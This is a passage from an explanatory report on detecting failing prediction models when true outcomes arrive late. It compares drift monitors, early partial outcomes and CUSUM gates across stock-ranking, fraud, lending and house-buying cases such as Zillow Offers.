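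A correct alarm can also be unhelpful. In Oda's covariate-shift streams, the existing model was 89.4 per cent accurate without adjustment, and retraining it with 2,000 new labels raised this only to 89.6 per cent. A gate that closed as soon as it detected changed inputs would have shut down a working model. In the streams where one rule replaced another, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4 to 86.2 per cent, but a monitor that checked only inputs raised no alarm.

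Some fast signals contain information about outcomes. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. In one experiment, signals from the agent's interaction with its environment detected 89 per cent of failures, compared with 44 per cent for monitoring its rewards, and had a median latency 4.4 times lower. An agent sees what happens after each action, so these signals can reveal that its actions no longer have their usual effects. They are closer to partial outcomes than to score-distribution drift, and a lender has no comparable signal on the day it grants a loan.

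If no fast signal can detect a likely failure, the operator can still prepare for it. In the mental health simulation, researchers weakened the link between treatment and each of the classifier's five most influential inputs, one at a time and by up to half. Only weakening the link with work interference pushed precision below 0.70 for several steps in a row. An operator who knew this before launch could use a small budget for quick labels on workers who report such interference.

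### What planted shifts leave out

Real shifts often mix kinds of change that simulations keep separate. Oda found that delay did not affect the monitor's ability to tell a change in inputs alone (covariate shift) from a change in their relationship to the outcomes, but the artificial streams contained only one kind at a time. Oda also analysed recordings of insects made while the temperature changed at known times, and found that every change affected both the inputs and their relationship to the outcomes. With late labels, a monitor would at first detect only the change in inputs. It might report covariate shift, which would be a reason to keep the model, until the labels showed that the model had failed.

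Each of these experiments also delays every label by the same amount. None tests the fraud case, in which complaints arrive over several months and the earliest are a biased sample.

Even the start of a planted failure can be uncertain if the researcher adds it to real data. Sadeghian and colleagues measured false alarms by counting how often each system retrained before the planted change. They treat the count as an upper limit because the original data also contained real changes, which may have justified some of the early retraining.

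A researcher's choice of when to simulate a change can decide the result. Sadeghian and colleagues built one stream to compare two rules for resuming retraining after corrupted data. One rule waits a fixed 5,000 samples, and the other resumes once the data look clean. The researchers placed a real change 500 samples after the corruption ended. The flexible rule resumed retraining 146 samples before the change, while the fixed rule was still waiting and scored about 2,000 points lower. Sadeghian and colleagues note that neither rule would have resumed in time if the change had come 200 samples earlier.

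A system can also be trained on the same kinds of shift used to test it. Lamaakal and colleagues trained their system to recognise shifts from simulated examples, including blurred images and swapped labels, and one of their three main test streams contains the same kinds of change. Systems cannot train on real failures in advance in this way. Awad and Sengar used artificial streams to develop advice on which methods are worth the computation they require, but found that this advice did not hold for real data.

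The mix of planted shifts also affects how good a fast signal looks. If half of the failures were as visible as Sanderink's corrupted images and the other half were strict concept shift, the overall AUROC would be about 0.73, assuming both groups are compared with the same good cases. If only one failure in ten were visible, it would be about 0.55. The experimenter chooses that proportion, but nobody knows it in advance for a stock ranker or a credit model.

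## Faster signals tested on the stock ranker's records

The stock ranker's gate relies on 20-day returns, so the newest ranking it can score is 20 trading days old. In the follow-up paper, Sanderink replayed the ranker's records from 2016 on to test two ways of shortening this wait. The first was monitoring drift in the inputs and scores, which needs no outcomes, and the second was scoring each ranking on its first five days of returns.

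### Drift as an early warning

The drift signal is a weighted sum of three parts, which Sanderink's first paper defines:

- **Feature drift (weight 0.4):** how far six inputs, including volatility, trading volume and recent momentum, are from their averages over the past 252 trading days, measured in standard deviations.
- **Score drift (0.3):** the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic between today's scores and those of the past 60 days.
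- **Return correlation (0.3):** the average correlation between pairs of shares over the past 20 days. When all shares move together, a ranking has fewer differences to exploit.

The follow-up paper's overview names the Population Stability Index for the first part, but its results section uses the definition above.

Sanderink tested whether this signal could predict when the gate's trailing average of RankIC would be low (below its 30th percentile). The AUROC was 0.626 five trading days ahead, 0.637 ten days ahead and 0.640 fifteen days ahead. After a spike in drift, a low average within ten days was 1.7 times as likely as usual. Disagreement between two models, the gate's other label-free signal, had an AUROC between 0.490 and 0.512, no better than guessing.

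However, most of what determines the trailing average ten days from now has already happened. With a 30-day half-life, labels that have already matured will still carry 79 per cent of the weight. The rest will belong to ten rankings that the model issued 10 to 19 days ago, and at least half of each ranking's 20-day return period has already passed. Drift can therefore predict a fall in the average without predicting a new failure. The decision to trade depends on today's ranking, and drift had an AUROC of only 0.524 for predicting whether that ranking would have a negative RankIC.

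*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a similar gap at other operators, where engineers use feature drift as a stand-in for lost performance even though the two are only weakly correlated.

### Feature drift weakened and score drift strengthened

The parts of the drift signal behaved differently before and after the end of 2023. The table shows how well each part predicted a low trailing average ten days ahead.

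| Signal | AUROC, 2016–2023 | AUROC, from 2024 on |
|---|---|---|
| Feature drift | 0.655 | 0.543 |
| Score drift | 0.504 | 0.650 |
| Return correlation | 0.497 | 0.582 |
| All three combined | 0.654 | 0.566 |

Sanderink suggests that the past 252 days became a poorer guide to normal conditions after 2024, which would explain why feature drift weakened.

An operator choosing weights at the end of 2023 would have kept feature drift and dropped score drift and correlation, just before their usefulness reversed. Shifting weight towards those two signals raises the combined AUROC to 0.639 for the period from 2024 on, but an operator would have needed the later data to know to do this. The shift also made the drift signal less useful as a same-day input to the gate, so Sanderink kept the original weights.

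The reversal may be due to chance. Every change in the table is smaller than 0.16, the standard deviation calculated earlier for the AUROC of a useless signal over this short period.

### Why combining the signals gave no lead

Sanderink combined drift with the trailing average in three ways: closing the gate when either signal raised an alarm, blending the two into one number, and using hysteresis. None of the combinations was useful in any of the many settings tried. At a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the median lead over the trailing average alone was 0 days. Blending changed the AUROC by less than 0.01. Fitting the weights of all three health signals to past data made the probability forecasts slightly worse, raising their mean squared error from 0.207 to 0.212.

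Under the either-signal rule, an extra signal can fail to help because it adds false alarms. The trailing average alone had a false-alarm rate of 11.2 per cent, and adding drift raised it to 18.0 per cent. To bring the rate down to 10 per cent, the operator has to make at least one signal less sensitive. If false alarms from the two signals were independent and the operator divided the 10 per cent equally between them, each signal could have a rate of only about 5 per cent. The trailing average would then have to fall further before the gate closed, so the alarm would come later in every failure that the drift signal did not detect.

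Drift tests can detect a problem earlier than error monitoring when the failure shows in the data. In *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of supply-chain forecasting, statistical drift tests took 6 days to detect a problem and a monitor of forecast errors took 12, but the drift tests gave more false alarms. *DriftGuard* grades its scenarios by how far the data distribution shifts, so the tests always had a shift to detect.

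### How the failures were dated and sorted

To compare the signals failure by failure, Sanderink counted a failure as starting when the five-day mean of RankIC fell below its 30th percentile for 2016–2023 and stayed there for at least three trading days. Starts had to be at least 20 trading days apart. These criteria give 39 failures, 33 of them in 2016–2023.

Most of these 33 failures are much smaller than the 2024 breakdown. About a third of all days had a negative RankIC, so the 30th percentile is only just below zero. By construction, about 30 per cent of days in 2016–2023 fall below it. This averages about 18 trading days per failure, slightly less than the label delay.

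Sanderink then averaged the drift signal over the 20 trading days before each failure. If that average was above the signal's 2016–2023 average, Sanderink classified the failure as visible in the inputs, and otherwise as concept shift. By this rule, 23 of the 39 failures were concept shift.

This makes one of the tests partly circular, as Sanderink acknowledges. The concept-shift group consists of failures that drift did not precede, so drift is bound to do badly on it. Drift's AUROC on this group was 0.393, lower than the 0.5 or so expected from a signal unrelated to the failures, probably because of how the group was chosen.

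The other group is more informative because the sorting favours drift there, but in a test on 90-day forecasts, drift did no better than the trailing average on these failures. Drift's AUROC was 0.04 lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.18 lower to 0.13 higher.

We also can't tell from the split how often real failures leave the inputs unchanged. Even if drift were unrelated to failures, it would be below average before roughly half of them, which is not far from the observed 59 per cent.

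### Scoring rankings after five days

The second approach uses partial outcomes and has three steps:

1. Five trading days after each ranking, calculate its RankIC from the shares' returns so far. This 5-day RankIC is available 15 trading days before the 20-day one.
2. Smooth the daily results with an EWMA that has a half-life of 10 trading days.
3. Add up the shortfalls with a CUSUM, C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + (μ₀ − x(t)) − κ).

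Here x(t) is the latest value, μ₀ is the normal level, and κ is an allowance that stops small shortfalls from adding up. Sanderink set κ to half a standard deviation, which makes a CUSUM well suited to detecting a fall of about one standard deviation. The alarm boundary gives a false-alarm rate of about 10 per cent in 2016–2023.

The partial-outcome monitor had an AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.714 for the trailing average of 20-day RankICs. The 95 per cent interval for the improvement runs from 0.030 to 0.132. The false-alarm rates were similar, at 9.9 and 8.6 per cent. Of the 21 concept-shift failures in 2016–2023, the partial-outcome monitor detected 10 and the trailing average detected 5. For the failures both detected, the partial-outcome monitor was earlier by a median of 25 trading days.

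### Where the 25 days come from

Earlier labels can explain at most 15 of the 25 days. The monitors also use different smoothing half-lives, 10 and 30 days, and only the partial-outcome monitor has a CUSUM.

The simplified gate from earlier helps separate these effects. RankIC falls from 0.072 to −0.112 on day 1, and the gate closes when the average drops below zero. No version in the table uses a CUSUM. The second column shows results if labels turn bad all at once, and the third if they worsen gradually. The last column gives the share of healthy days on which noise alone would close the gate, allowing for overlap between labels.

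| Average used by the gate | Closes if labels turn bad at once | Closes if labels worsen gradually | Closed on healthy days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-day RankIC, half-life 30 | Day 42 | Day 32 | 19% |
| 20-day RankIC, half-life 10 | Day 28 | Day 18 | 28% |
| 5-day RankIC, half-life 10 | Day 13 | Day 10 | 16% |

The shorter half-life saves 14 days whether labels turn bad at once or worsen gradually. The shorter returns save another 15 days in the first case but only 8 in the second, because the 20-day returns then also give some early warning. The measured lead of 25 days lies between the two totals of 29 and 22 days, so the shorter half-life and shorter returns could account for all of it.

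The CUSUM may still have helped, for example by catching failures that a plain average would miss. Testing this would require a CUSUM on the 20-day RankIC or a plain average of the 5-day RankIC. Sanderink reports neither.

An operator can't get the same benefit just by shortening the half-life with 20-day returns, because that raises the share of healthy days lost from 19 to 28 per cent (last column). Five-day returns overlap much less, so they can be smoothed more lightly without adding noise.

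The example may overstate how useful the 5-day RankIC is, because it assumes the same healthy level and daily noise as for the 20-day version. In Sanderink's first paper, the ranker's average RankIC in 2016–2023 was 0.192 for 90-day returns, 0.160 for 60-day and 0.072 for 20-day, so it may be lower still for 5-day returns. If both the healthy level and the fall were half as large, the gate would close on the same day in a real failure, but it would also be closed on about 31 per cent of healthy days. The measured comparison, made at similar false-alarm rates, is therefore better evidence that the 5-day signal is useful than the example is.

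### How far the result can be trusted

The trailing average caught only five of the concept-shift failures, so the median lead of 25 days comes from at most five cases. The difference between 10 and 5 catches is also weak evidence that the partial-outcome monitor is better. In the most favourable case, it caught the same five failures and five more. If the two monitors were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 16.

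Sanderink also set the monitor's boundary using the years in which these 21 failures occurred. From 2024 on, with the settings fixed, the partial-outcome monitor again had the higher AUROC, 0.775 compared with 0.685. But that period has only six failures, two of which count as concept shift.

All the results come from one group of at most 100 shares. Sanderink compiled the list knowing which companies had become important in artificial intelligence, then applied it to the whole period from 2016. The ranker may therefore have looked better on these shares than it would have on a list made in 2016. This bias does not necessarily favour one monitor over the other. In a broader market, however, the ranker's failures could differ in length or depth, and the 5-day RankIC might be a poorer guide to the 20-day RankIC.

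The lead also applies to fairly sharp drops. A slow loss of skill takes much longer to confirm, and a CUSUM does not change that:

- Sanderink calculates that detecting a fall of 0.028 in the 20-day RankIC would take at least 722 trading days. Without correlation between successive days it would take about 60, so less overlap would help here too.
- *Propose, Don't Judge* (2026) tests a rule for retiring investment signals that have stopped working. In simulations, the median delay was 204 to 322 days, depending on how the signal decayed. A carefully calibrated CUSUM was about as fast.
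- The statistician Emmanuel Yashchin and his co-authors found that a CUSUM can tell in 40 months that a fund manager is only matching the benchmark. They contrast this with the common claim that it takes 40 years to establish whether a manager beats it.

### No trading gain was measured

Sanderink compares seven gated trading policies, all of which use the original gate. The paper reports only detection results for the partial-outcome monitor and does not test whether the earlier alarms would have made money.

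A faster alarm would not necessarily raise returns. Over the full period, every gated policy had a lower Sharpe ratio than trading without a gate, partly because the portfolio sometimes made money when RankIC was poor. An earlier alarm based on RankIC would have the same problem.

The break-even calculation suggests that 5-day labels could help, assuming again that the 5-day RankIC behaves like the 20-day one. For a gate with a threshold of 0.03 and a half-life of 10 days, a severe failure must last at least 49 trading days for the gate to break even with 20-day labels. With 5-day labels, the failure has to last only 23 days, because the gate closes on day 9 instead of day 24 and also reopens sooner. But the failures in Sanderink's list average about 18 days, and many are probably milder than the one in this example. False alarms would further reduce any benefit.

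### The 2026 alert log

Sanderink also reports that in March and April 2026, the gate in a later version of the monitoring system stayed open after a tariff announcement, while a separate rule cut positions.

The drift alarm came before the tariff announcement of 2 April. On 13 March, the Population Stability Index was 1.93 for volatility and 1.85 for trading volume, far above the system's critical level of 0.50. Drift in past volatility could hardly have predicted a political announcement, and the model was already doing badly, with an average RankIC of about −0.145 in the first quarter.

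On 6 April, the gate value was 0.330, above the warning level of 0.30. Once that week's very poor result entered the average, it fell to 0.247 on 13 April. The system cut positions that day because only one of the last four weeks had a positive RankIC and the drift index was 0.645. A second warning followed on 20 April, when the gate value was 0.249.

The weekly results were 5-day RankICs, so partial outcomes contributed to the decision to cut positions. But the system used a simple count and a four-week average, and the list of alerts does not include the CUSUM, so the episode can't confirm the 25-day lead.

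The operator also replaced the model three times during these weeks. One version lasted only a day because a bug left two of its inputs without values. The drift index compares recent inputs with a model's own training data, so the March and April figures aren't directly comparable.

The log covers four weekly signals. Sanderink notes that low gate values accompanied negative RankICs in every week of the episode, but the same would be true of a gate that was always low. Measuring the false-alarm rate would also require data from healthy weeks, and measuring typical detection latency would require more than one failure. The log also can't be used to tell whether the system made money, because problems matching its records with the broker's made the trading results unreliable.

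## Fraud and lending models replayed with labels that arrive months late

Labels take longer to arrive for fraud and lending models than for the stock ranker, but most of these models receive far more labels a day. In the earlier calculation, a fraud model with 10,000 labels a day needed less than two days of labels to provide enough evidence for an alarm, so label delay accounted for almost all of the wait. An early signal that arrives a month sooner could therefore trigger the alarm nearly a month earlier. For the stock ranker, noise in the early returns can cancel much of the time saved.

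Early signals in these fields are harder to interpret, however. Fraudsters change their methods when a model starts to block them, whereas a model that ranks shares doesn't face this kind of evasion. Outcomes for one day's payments arrive over several months. The model's decisions also affect which outcomes become known. Prati and de Faria warn that this can bias accuracy calculated only from the labels that arrive, and waiting longer doesn't remove the bias.

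### Retraining at a Luxembourg bank

In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues, some of them from the bank BGL BNP Paribas, studied a system at the bank that classifies transactions as accepted or refused. Because the system is sensitive, they built a model similar to the production one. They trained it on 400,000 transactions and replayed nearly 700,000 later ones.

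This bank retrains its model when drift is detected, which adds another delay. Labels take 10 days to arrive, and a new model then spends 28 days in quality checks and manual validation. The replay treats both delays as constant, so the old model stays in use for 38 days after the point in the data where a detector finds drift. Faster detection from inputs alone doesn't bring the replacement sooner here, because retraining still has to wait for the labels of the newest training data.

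The study compared 15 drift detectors with retraining on a fixed timetable. It scored them by the Matthews correlation coefficient, a correlation between predicted and actual classes that is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. The best schedule scored 0.5909 without delays and 0.5871 with them. Simonetto and colleagues report that ignoring the delays overstates the benefit of drift detectors by up to 39.86 per cent. If that figure refers to these two scores, the model would have scored about 0.578 without retraining, and about 72 per cent of the benefit of retraining remained with delays.

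Both scores come from the best of many settings tried on the same data, so a bank choosing its settings in advance would probably gain less. The Page-Hinkley detector did best without delays, but HDDM-W did best with them. With delays, HDDM-W beat the best fixed retraining schedule with 32 retrainings, compared with the schedule's 136.

Retraining probably kept most of its benefit despite the delay because the model declined slowly. Without retraining, the model's score peaked about halfway through the replay of roughly three and a half years and then tended to fall. A delay of 38 days is short by comparison. But the score also ranged from 0.517 to 0.610 between batches of 20,000 transactions, each covering about 38 days. That range is roughly ten times the gain from retraining, so a lasting decline would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary variation with a gate based on this score.

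With the same delays, no retraining schedule beat keeping the original model on a set of electricity prices. Retraining did help when the total delay was 10 days. Simonetto and colleagues also tested loans from Lending Club, a US online lender, but kept the bank's 10-day label delay. Loan outcomes take one to three years, so we can conclude little about lending from that test.

### Monitoring payments without labels

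Solozobov's two 2026 papers use realistic delays and ask what a monitor can detect before any labels arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, which deals with fraud, lists seven kinds of substitute signal:

- shifts in the model's scores
- drift in its inputs
- the model's uncertainty
- disagreement between models
- operational traces, such as how often staff override a decision
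- early outcomes
- approximate labels from other sources, such as card network alerts

The experiments test scores, inputs and uncertainty on IEEE-CIS, a public set of 590,540 online payments made over 182 days. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days and altered the next five 30-day windows in three ways. One version added growing noise to three inputs, another added noise and changed some labels, and the third relabelled a growing share of frauds as legitimate without changing the inputs.

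The signals feed into a score from 0 to 1, meant to show whether the evidence about the model is still good enough. Solozobov counts a change as detected if this score is more than 0.05 below its value for an unaltered copy of the same window. An operator has no such copy, so the table also gives the first window in which the score falls below 0.5, the paper's limit for insufficient evidence. It also gives the model's F1, which combines the share of its fraud warnings that are correct with the share of frauds it catches.

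| Change to the data | Windows counted as detected | Score first below 0.5 | F1 in the last window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Window 4 | 0.142 |
| Noise in inputs | 5 of 5 | Window 2 | 0.123 |
| Noise and changed labels | 5 of 5 | Window 3 | 0.041 |
| Frauds relabelled, inputs unchanged | 0 of 5 | Window 4 | 0.008 |

Noise in the inputs did the least harm but triggered the earliest alarm. It counted as detected in the first window, although F1 was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it. Relabelling did the most damage but did not change the score. With or without relabelling, the score fell below 0.5 in window 4 because half of its weight depends on how old the labels are and how many have arrived.

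Relabelling imitates a new fraud method imperfectly because it makes fraud rarer. By the last window, only 0.2 per cent of payments still counted as fraud. F1 would fall as fraud became rarer even if the model caught the same share of the remaining frauds. With a real new method, some payments that look honest would instead be fraudulent. Solozobov acknowledges that the monitors would miss this too if the distribution of the inputs stayed the same. Once labels arrive, Prati and de Faria suggest tracking the share of frauds caught and the share of honest payments not flagged, since neither changes just because fraud becomes rarer.

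### An alarm that never switched off

For lending, Solozobov used 1.37 million Lending Club loans granted between 2008 and 2018. A model trained on the 2008 loans scored all the later ones, while four monitors tracked its scores, inputs, uncertainty and confidence. Reversing up to 25 per cent of the repayment labels changed none of the signals, because the monitors never use labels. Solozobov treats this result as a check on the software.

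On the unaltered data, input drift passed its alarm threshold in 2009, the first year monitored. The combined alarm reached "critical" in 2011 and stayed there until the records ended. The default rate was 15 per cent in 2011 and 27 per cent in 2017, but the combined alarm was already at its highest level and could not show that conditions were getting worse. From 2012 all four monitors were firing, so adding noise to the inputs no longer changed the combined alarm.

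Solozobov describes this as a stress test, because a working lender would retrain its model and update the reference period. A newer reference would quieten the alarm, but it could also make a failing year look normal. The study doesn't measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from the results whether the alarm in 2011 was justified.

### Predicting errors at Mastercard

Label-free monitoring did better in a replay at the card company Mastercard. In *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a second, more complex model to predict which of the fraud model's decisions would be wrong. The system adds up the predicted errors to estimate how many false alarms the fraud model raises and what share of fraud, by value, it catches. It warns the operator when the first estimate rises or the second falls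 by more than a quarter.

The warning came in month 4 of the test on both the transaction data and the account data. Drift statistics and measures of the model's confidence gave warnings in month 5 or 6. On the transaction data, false alarms rose by 201 per cent over six months, compared with a predicted 170 per cent. The share of fraud caught fell by 56 per cent, compared with a predicted 34 per cent. On the account data, the share of fraud caught fell by 32 per cent, compared with a predicted 51 per cent.

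In the stock replay, drift gave no earlier warning than the trailing average. But the Mastercard result suggests that some real failures of fraud models are visible in the inputs, because an error predictor that uses only inputs could not detect them otherwise.

The lead of one or two months is less certain than it looks. Sethi and colleagues trained the fraud model on months 1 and 2, trained the error predictor on month 3 and began the test in month 4, but they give the label delay as one to six months. With a six-month delay, the last labels for month 3 would arrive at the end of month 9, after the test was over, so the error predictor could not have been trained in time to give its warning. With a one-month delay, it could have been ready after the first month of the test. The published formula for the estimated share of fraud caught also divides by the true value of all fraud, which nobody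 knows until the labels arrive. The estimate of false alarms does not have this problem.

Each data set contains only one decline, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for the warnings. We therefore can't tell how often the system would have warned about a healthy model.

### Fraud alerts that analysts check

Banks get a few true labels quickly. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes these labels, which analysts provide, from the many that arrive later. In the follow-up, *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017), the model ranks the payments authorised each day, and analysts call the holders of the riskiest cards to ask whether they made the payments. The researchers assumed that analysts could check 100 cards a day. *The Importance of Future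 Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) puts the wait for such a check at between a few minutes and several days, depending on the risk.

Analysts' labels are valuable for training. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues replayed more than 75 million payments, assuming that labels from sources other than analysts arrived after a week. On the 2014–2015 data, 61 per cent of alerts were correct when a single model was trained on all the available labels. Training separate models on analysts' labels and late labels, then averaging their predictions, raised this to 77 per cent.

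They are less suitable for judging whether the model still works. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a day, each on a different card, and analysts check the 100 riskiest:

| Situation | Frauds that day | Frauds among the 100 alerts | Share of alerts that are correct | Share of frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 200 | 80 | 80% | 40% |
| New fraud method that the model misses | 400 | 80 | 80% | 20% |
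| Half as much fraud, same model skill | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40% |

A gate based on the share of correct alerts stays open when the model misses the new fraud method, and may close just because fraud becomes rarer. In the real records, the share of correct alerts also depended on the amount of fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that alerts were most precise in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, and did poorly in October 2014, the month with the fewest.

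An adjusted measure of fraud detection divides the number of fraudulent cards analysts find by the largest number they could have found. If 50 cards are fraudulent and the analysts' 100 checks find 40 of them, the result is 80 per cent, whereas dividing by the number of checks gives 40 per cent. But the bank learns how many cards were fraudulent only after the usual label delay, so the adjusted figure can't serve as an early warning.

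A common statistical remedy gives more weight to the kinds of payment that analysts rarely check. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used this remedy to train a model on analysts' labels, the share of correct alerts fell from 73 to 68 per cent in one data set and from 73 to 59 per cent in the other. Analysts choose payments that look fraudulent, so the weights reduced the influence of the cases the model needed to learn from. The remedy worked when the researchers selected payments by amount instead of risk, but weighting cannot supply information about a type of fraud that analysts never see.

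### Random checks

Checking payments at random removes the selection bias, but fraud is so rare that detecting a change takes many checks. In the example, the payments outside the top 100 normally include 120 frauds a day, and 320 after the new method appears. With 100 random checks a day, analysts would find a fraud about every eight days before the change and every three days after it. The CUSUM formula gives a detection delay of about 61 days if one false alarm is allowed in 1,000 days. With 1,000 checks a day the delay would be about 6 days, but these analysts can make only a tenth of that number. Comparing early complaints with the usual number at the same age could be faster than 100 random checks a day, if customers complain as quickly as before.

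*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) builds a strict performance gate from random checks. The model may approve or block payments on its own only while recent evidence shows that its error rate is acceptable.

Deng first proves that past labels and current scores can't guarantee this by themselves. Two situations can have identical records up to today, even though today's automatic decisions are all correct in one and all wrong in the other. A gate receives the same information in both, so it must make the same choice. A guarantee therefore requires assuming some limit on how fast the error rate can change.

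Deng's gate therefore opens only if

U + L × (average age of the labels) ≤ the permitted error rate,

where U is a cautious upper estimate of the error rate from random checks and L is the largest daily increase the operator thinks possible. In one example from the IEEE-CIS payments, analysts had checked 6,643 payments and found 85 errors. U was 1.906 per cent, just under the 2 per cent limit, and the labels were 15 days old on average. The gate opened because this run assumed no change at all. By the same formula, it would have stayed closed for this group if L had been more than about 0.006 percentage points a day.

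The model could handle 84 per cent of the IEEE-CIS payments alone when L was zero, 53 per cent when L was 1 per cent of the permitted error rate per day, and 5 per cent when L was 2.5 per cent. At 1 per cent a day, L alone uses up the whole permitted error rate once labels average 100 days old, so the gate can't open even if the checks found no errors. An operator who relies on complaints that take that long would have to assume that fraud changes very slowly in order to open the gate.

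In simulations on IEEE-CIS payments, increasing the share checked at random first reduced the analysts' work and then increased it. With labels three days late, analysts had to review 27 per cent of payments when the random checks covered 5 per cent. Their workload fell to 23 per cent when the checks covered 10 per cent, because the model could handle more payments alone, but rose to 38 per cent when they covered 30 per cent. The data suit these audits because 3.5 per cent of the payments are fraudulent, about 17 times the share in Dal Pozzolo's records.

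### First missed payments and refused loans

A lender has an early outcome too, because it can see within about a month whether a new borrower makes the first payment. Suppose it grants 1,000 loans a month, and the share of borrowers who miss the first payment rises from 3 to 4.5 per cent. If the lender accepts one false alarm in ten years, it needs about 3,500 loans to detect the change, according to the CUSUM formula. Granting those loans takes three and a half months, and the first payment is due a month later, so the alarm comes after four and a half months. Final outcomes take one to three years.

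First payments can give a misleading picture of later defaults. If the lender stops collecting payments automatically, more borrowers may forget the first one without any increase in defaults. If many borrowers lose their jobs a year later, defaults rise even though the first payments were normal. *Mind the Gap* describes a similar trade-off at Meta, where models predict whether customers will fail to pay. The final outcomes take weeks or months to arrive, so Meta also trains its models on short-term substitutes, which keep the models more up to date but add noise.

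Refusing applicants can also make a failure seem to end. Suppose that half of the lender's 1,000 monthly applicants are higher-risk, and that after rents rise, missed first payments increase by half in both groups:

| Situation | Missed, lower-risk | Missed, higher-risk | Missed, all loans granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rents rise | 10 of 500 | 20 of 500 | 3% |
| After rents rise | 15 of 500 | 30 of 500 | 4.5% |
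| After rents rise, higher-risk applicants refused | 15 of 500 | No loans | 3% |

When the lender refuses the higher-risk group, the overall rate returns to its old level of 3 per cent. A gate that compares the overall rate with that level would reopen, although borrowers in both groups are still missing payments more often than before. Comparing the lower-risk group with its own past rate of 2 per cent avoids this mistake but gives no information about the group that no longer receives loans.

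The same gap hides the opposite error, when the refused applicants would be good customers again and the lender loses their business without seeing accuracy fall. A replay can't correct for this because records such as Solozobov's Lending Club data contain only accepted applications.

To find out whether the rate of missed first payments in the higher-risk group has fallen from 6 per cent back to 4, the lender in the example has to grant some loans that it would otherwise refuse. It needs roughly 750 of these trial loans to get evidence of about 20 to 1 in favour of a recovery. At 50 a month, that takes 15 months, even though the lender learns within a month whether each borrower made the first payment.

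## Records of deployed systems

In a historical replay, a gate closes as soon as its average crosses the threshold, but in a company or hospital, people also have to believe the warning, find its cause and agree on a response. Four cases have enough published dates to trace these steps: stock funds in August 2007, a house-buying business in 2021, a hospital alert system in 2020, and chat assistants in 2025 and 2026. None of the accounts mentions an automatic performance gate, so they can't show how well gates work in practice, but they record which signals changed first and how long people took to act.

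### Stock funds in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, many hedge funds that used models to buy some shares and sell others short suffered unprecedented losses. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) studied hedge-fund returns and a simulated strategy. They concluded that at least one large fund or trading desk probably had to close its positions quickly, perhaps because its lenders demanded more collateral.

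Many funds held similar positions. When one of them sold the shares it owned and bought back those it had sold short, prices moved against the others. The funds' rankings then failed for most shares at once, even if nothing had changed at the companies.

In a second study with the same title, Khandani and Lo used simulations to time the selling to within minutes. Together the two studies give this sequence:

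| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Funds reduce their positions |
| 1 August | A first wave of selling lasts from 10:45 to 11:30 in the morning |
| 6 August | A second wave lasts from the opening of the market until 1 p.m. |
| 8 August | Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares start to withdraw their money |
| 9 August | Stop-loss rules and cuts in borrowing cause further losses |
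| 10 August | The strategies rebound |

These funds had almost no label delay, because market prices showed their losses every day. Knowing about the losses did not help the funds that sold on 9 August. Suppose a portfolio falls from 100 to 90 in three days and rebounds to 97 on the fourth. A fund that holds ends with 97, one that sells everything at the bottom ends with 90, and one that sells half ends with 93.5. Stop-loss theory predicts this for losses that reverse, but it assumes that selling does not affect the portfolio's returns. In August 2007 the sales moved prices, so one fund's safeguard added to other funds' losses.

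A gate that waited for 20-day returns would have reacted too late to add to the selling. The return on a ranking issued on 6 August was not complete until 4 September. The 20-day returns on rankings from 13 July to 3 August covered the whole week of the crisis, so the rebound would have offset part of the losses before those labels matured. The gate might have stayed open throughout, which would have suited a fund that could survive the week, but a fund that traded with borrowed money might have had to sell anyway.

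The length of the failure depended on the strategy. In the published version of the second study, Khandani and Lo (2011) date the trouble in portfolios built on five common stock-picking factors from July to the end of 2007. But a simulated short-term market-making strategy lost heavily only in the week of 6 August and was profitable before and after it. In the earlier example, the gates based on a moving average needed a severe failure of 49 to 122 trading days to break even. They would have been useless in a one-week failure, but could have helped in one that lasted nearly six months if the losses were large enough.

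### Zillow's house purchases in 2021

Zillow, a US property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought houses directly from their owners and resold them. It couldn't know for certain whether it had paid too much for a house until the house sold, often months later.

Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million in its third-quarter 2021 results because it had bought homes that quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. The failure therefore happened between July and September, but the results don't give an exact day.

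According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), the first public sign of trouble came on 17 October, when Bloomberg reported that Zillow would make no new offers for the rest of the year. Zillow blamed a labour shortage. On 1 November Bloomberg reported that the company was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion. The next day Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut a quarter of its staff. The pause came between 17 days and three and a half months after the overpriced purchases.

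Zillow recognised the loss before all the houses had sold. It compared purchase prices with new estimates of resale prices, which a company can produce at any time without waiting for labels. But these estimates required Zillow to forecast the same prices it had just misjudged.

The label delay also grew. Zillow Group reported that it lacked the capacity to resell homes as fast as planned, which pushed some sales from the third quarter into the fourth. Calculations with a fixed τ miss this effect. A buyer that expands faster than it can repair and sell its houses waits longer to learn whether its prices were right, and meanwhile buys more houses at those prices.

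Zillow could not end its losses immediately by stopping new offers. When it announced the closure, it owned about 9,800 homes and had about 8,200 under contract, according to RISMedia (2021). Zillow Group expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy, which was about 45 per cent of the total loss for the third and fourth quarters. For a business like this, the time from an alarm to the end of losses includes the time needed to complete or cancel existing contracts.

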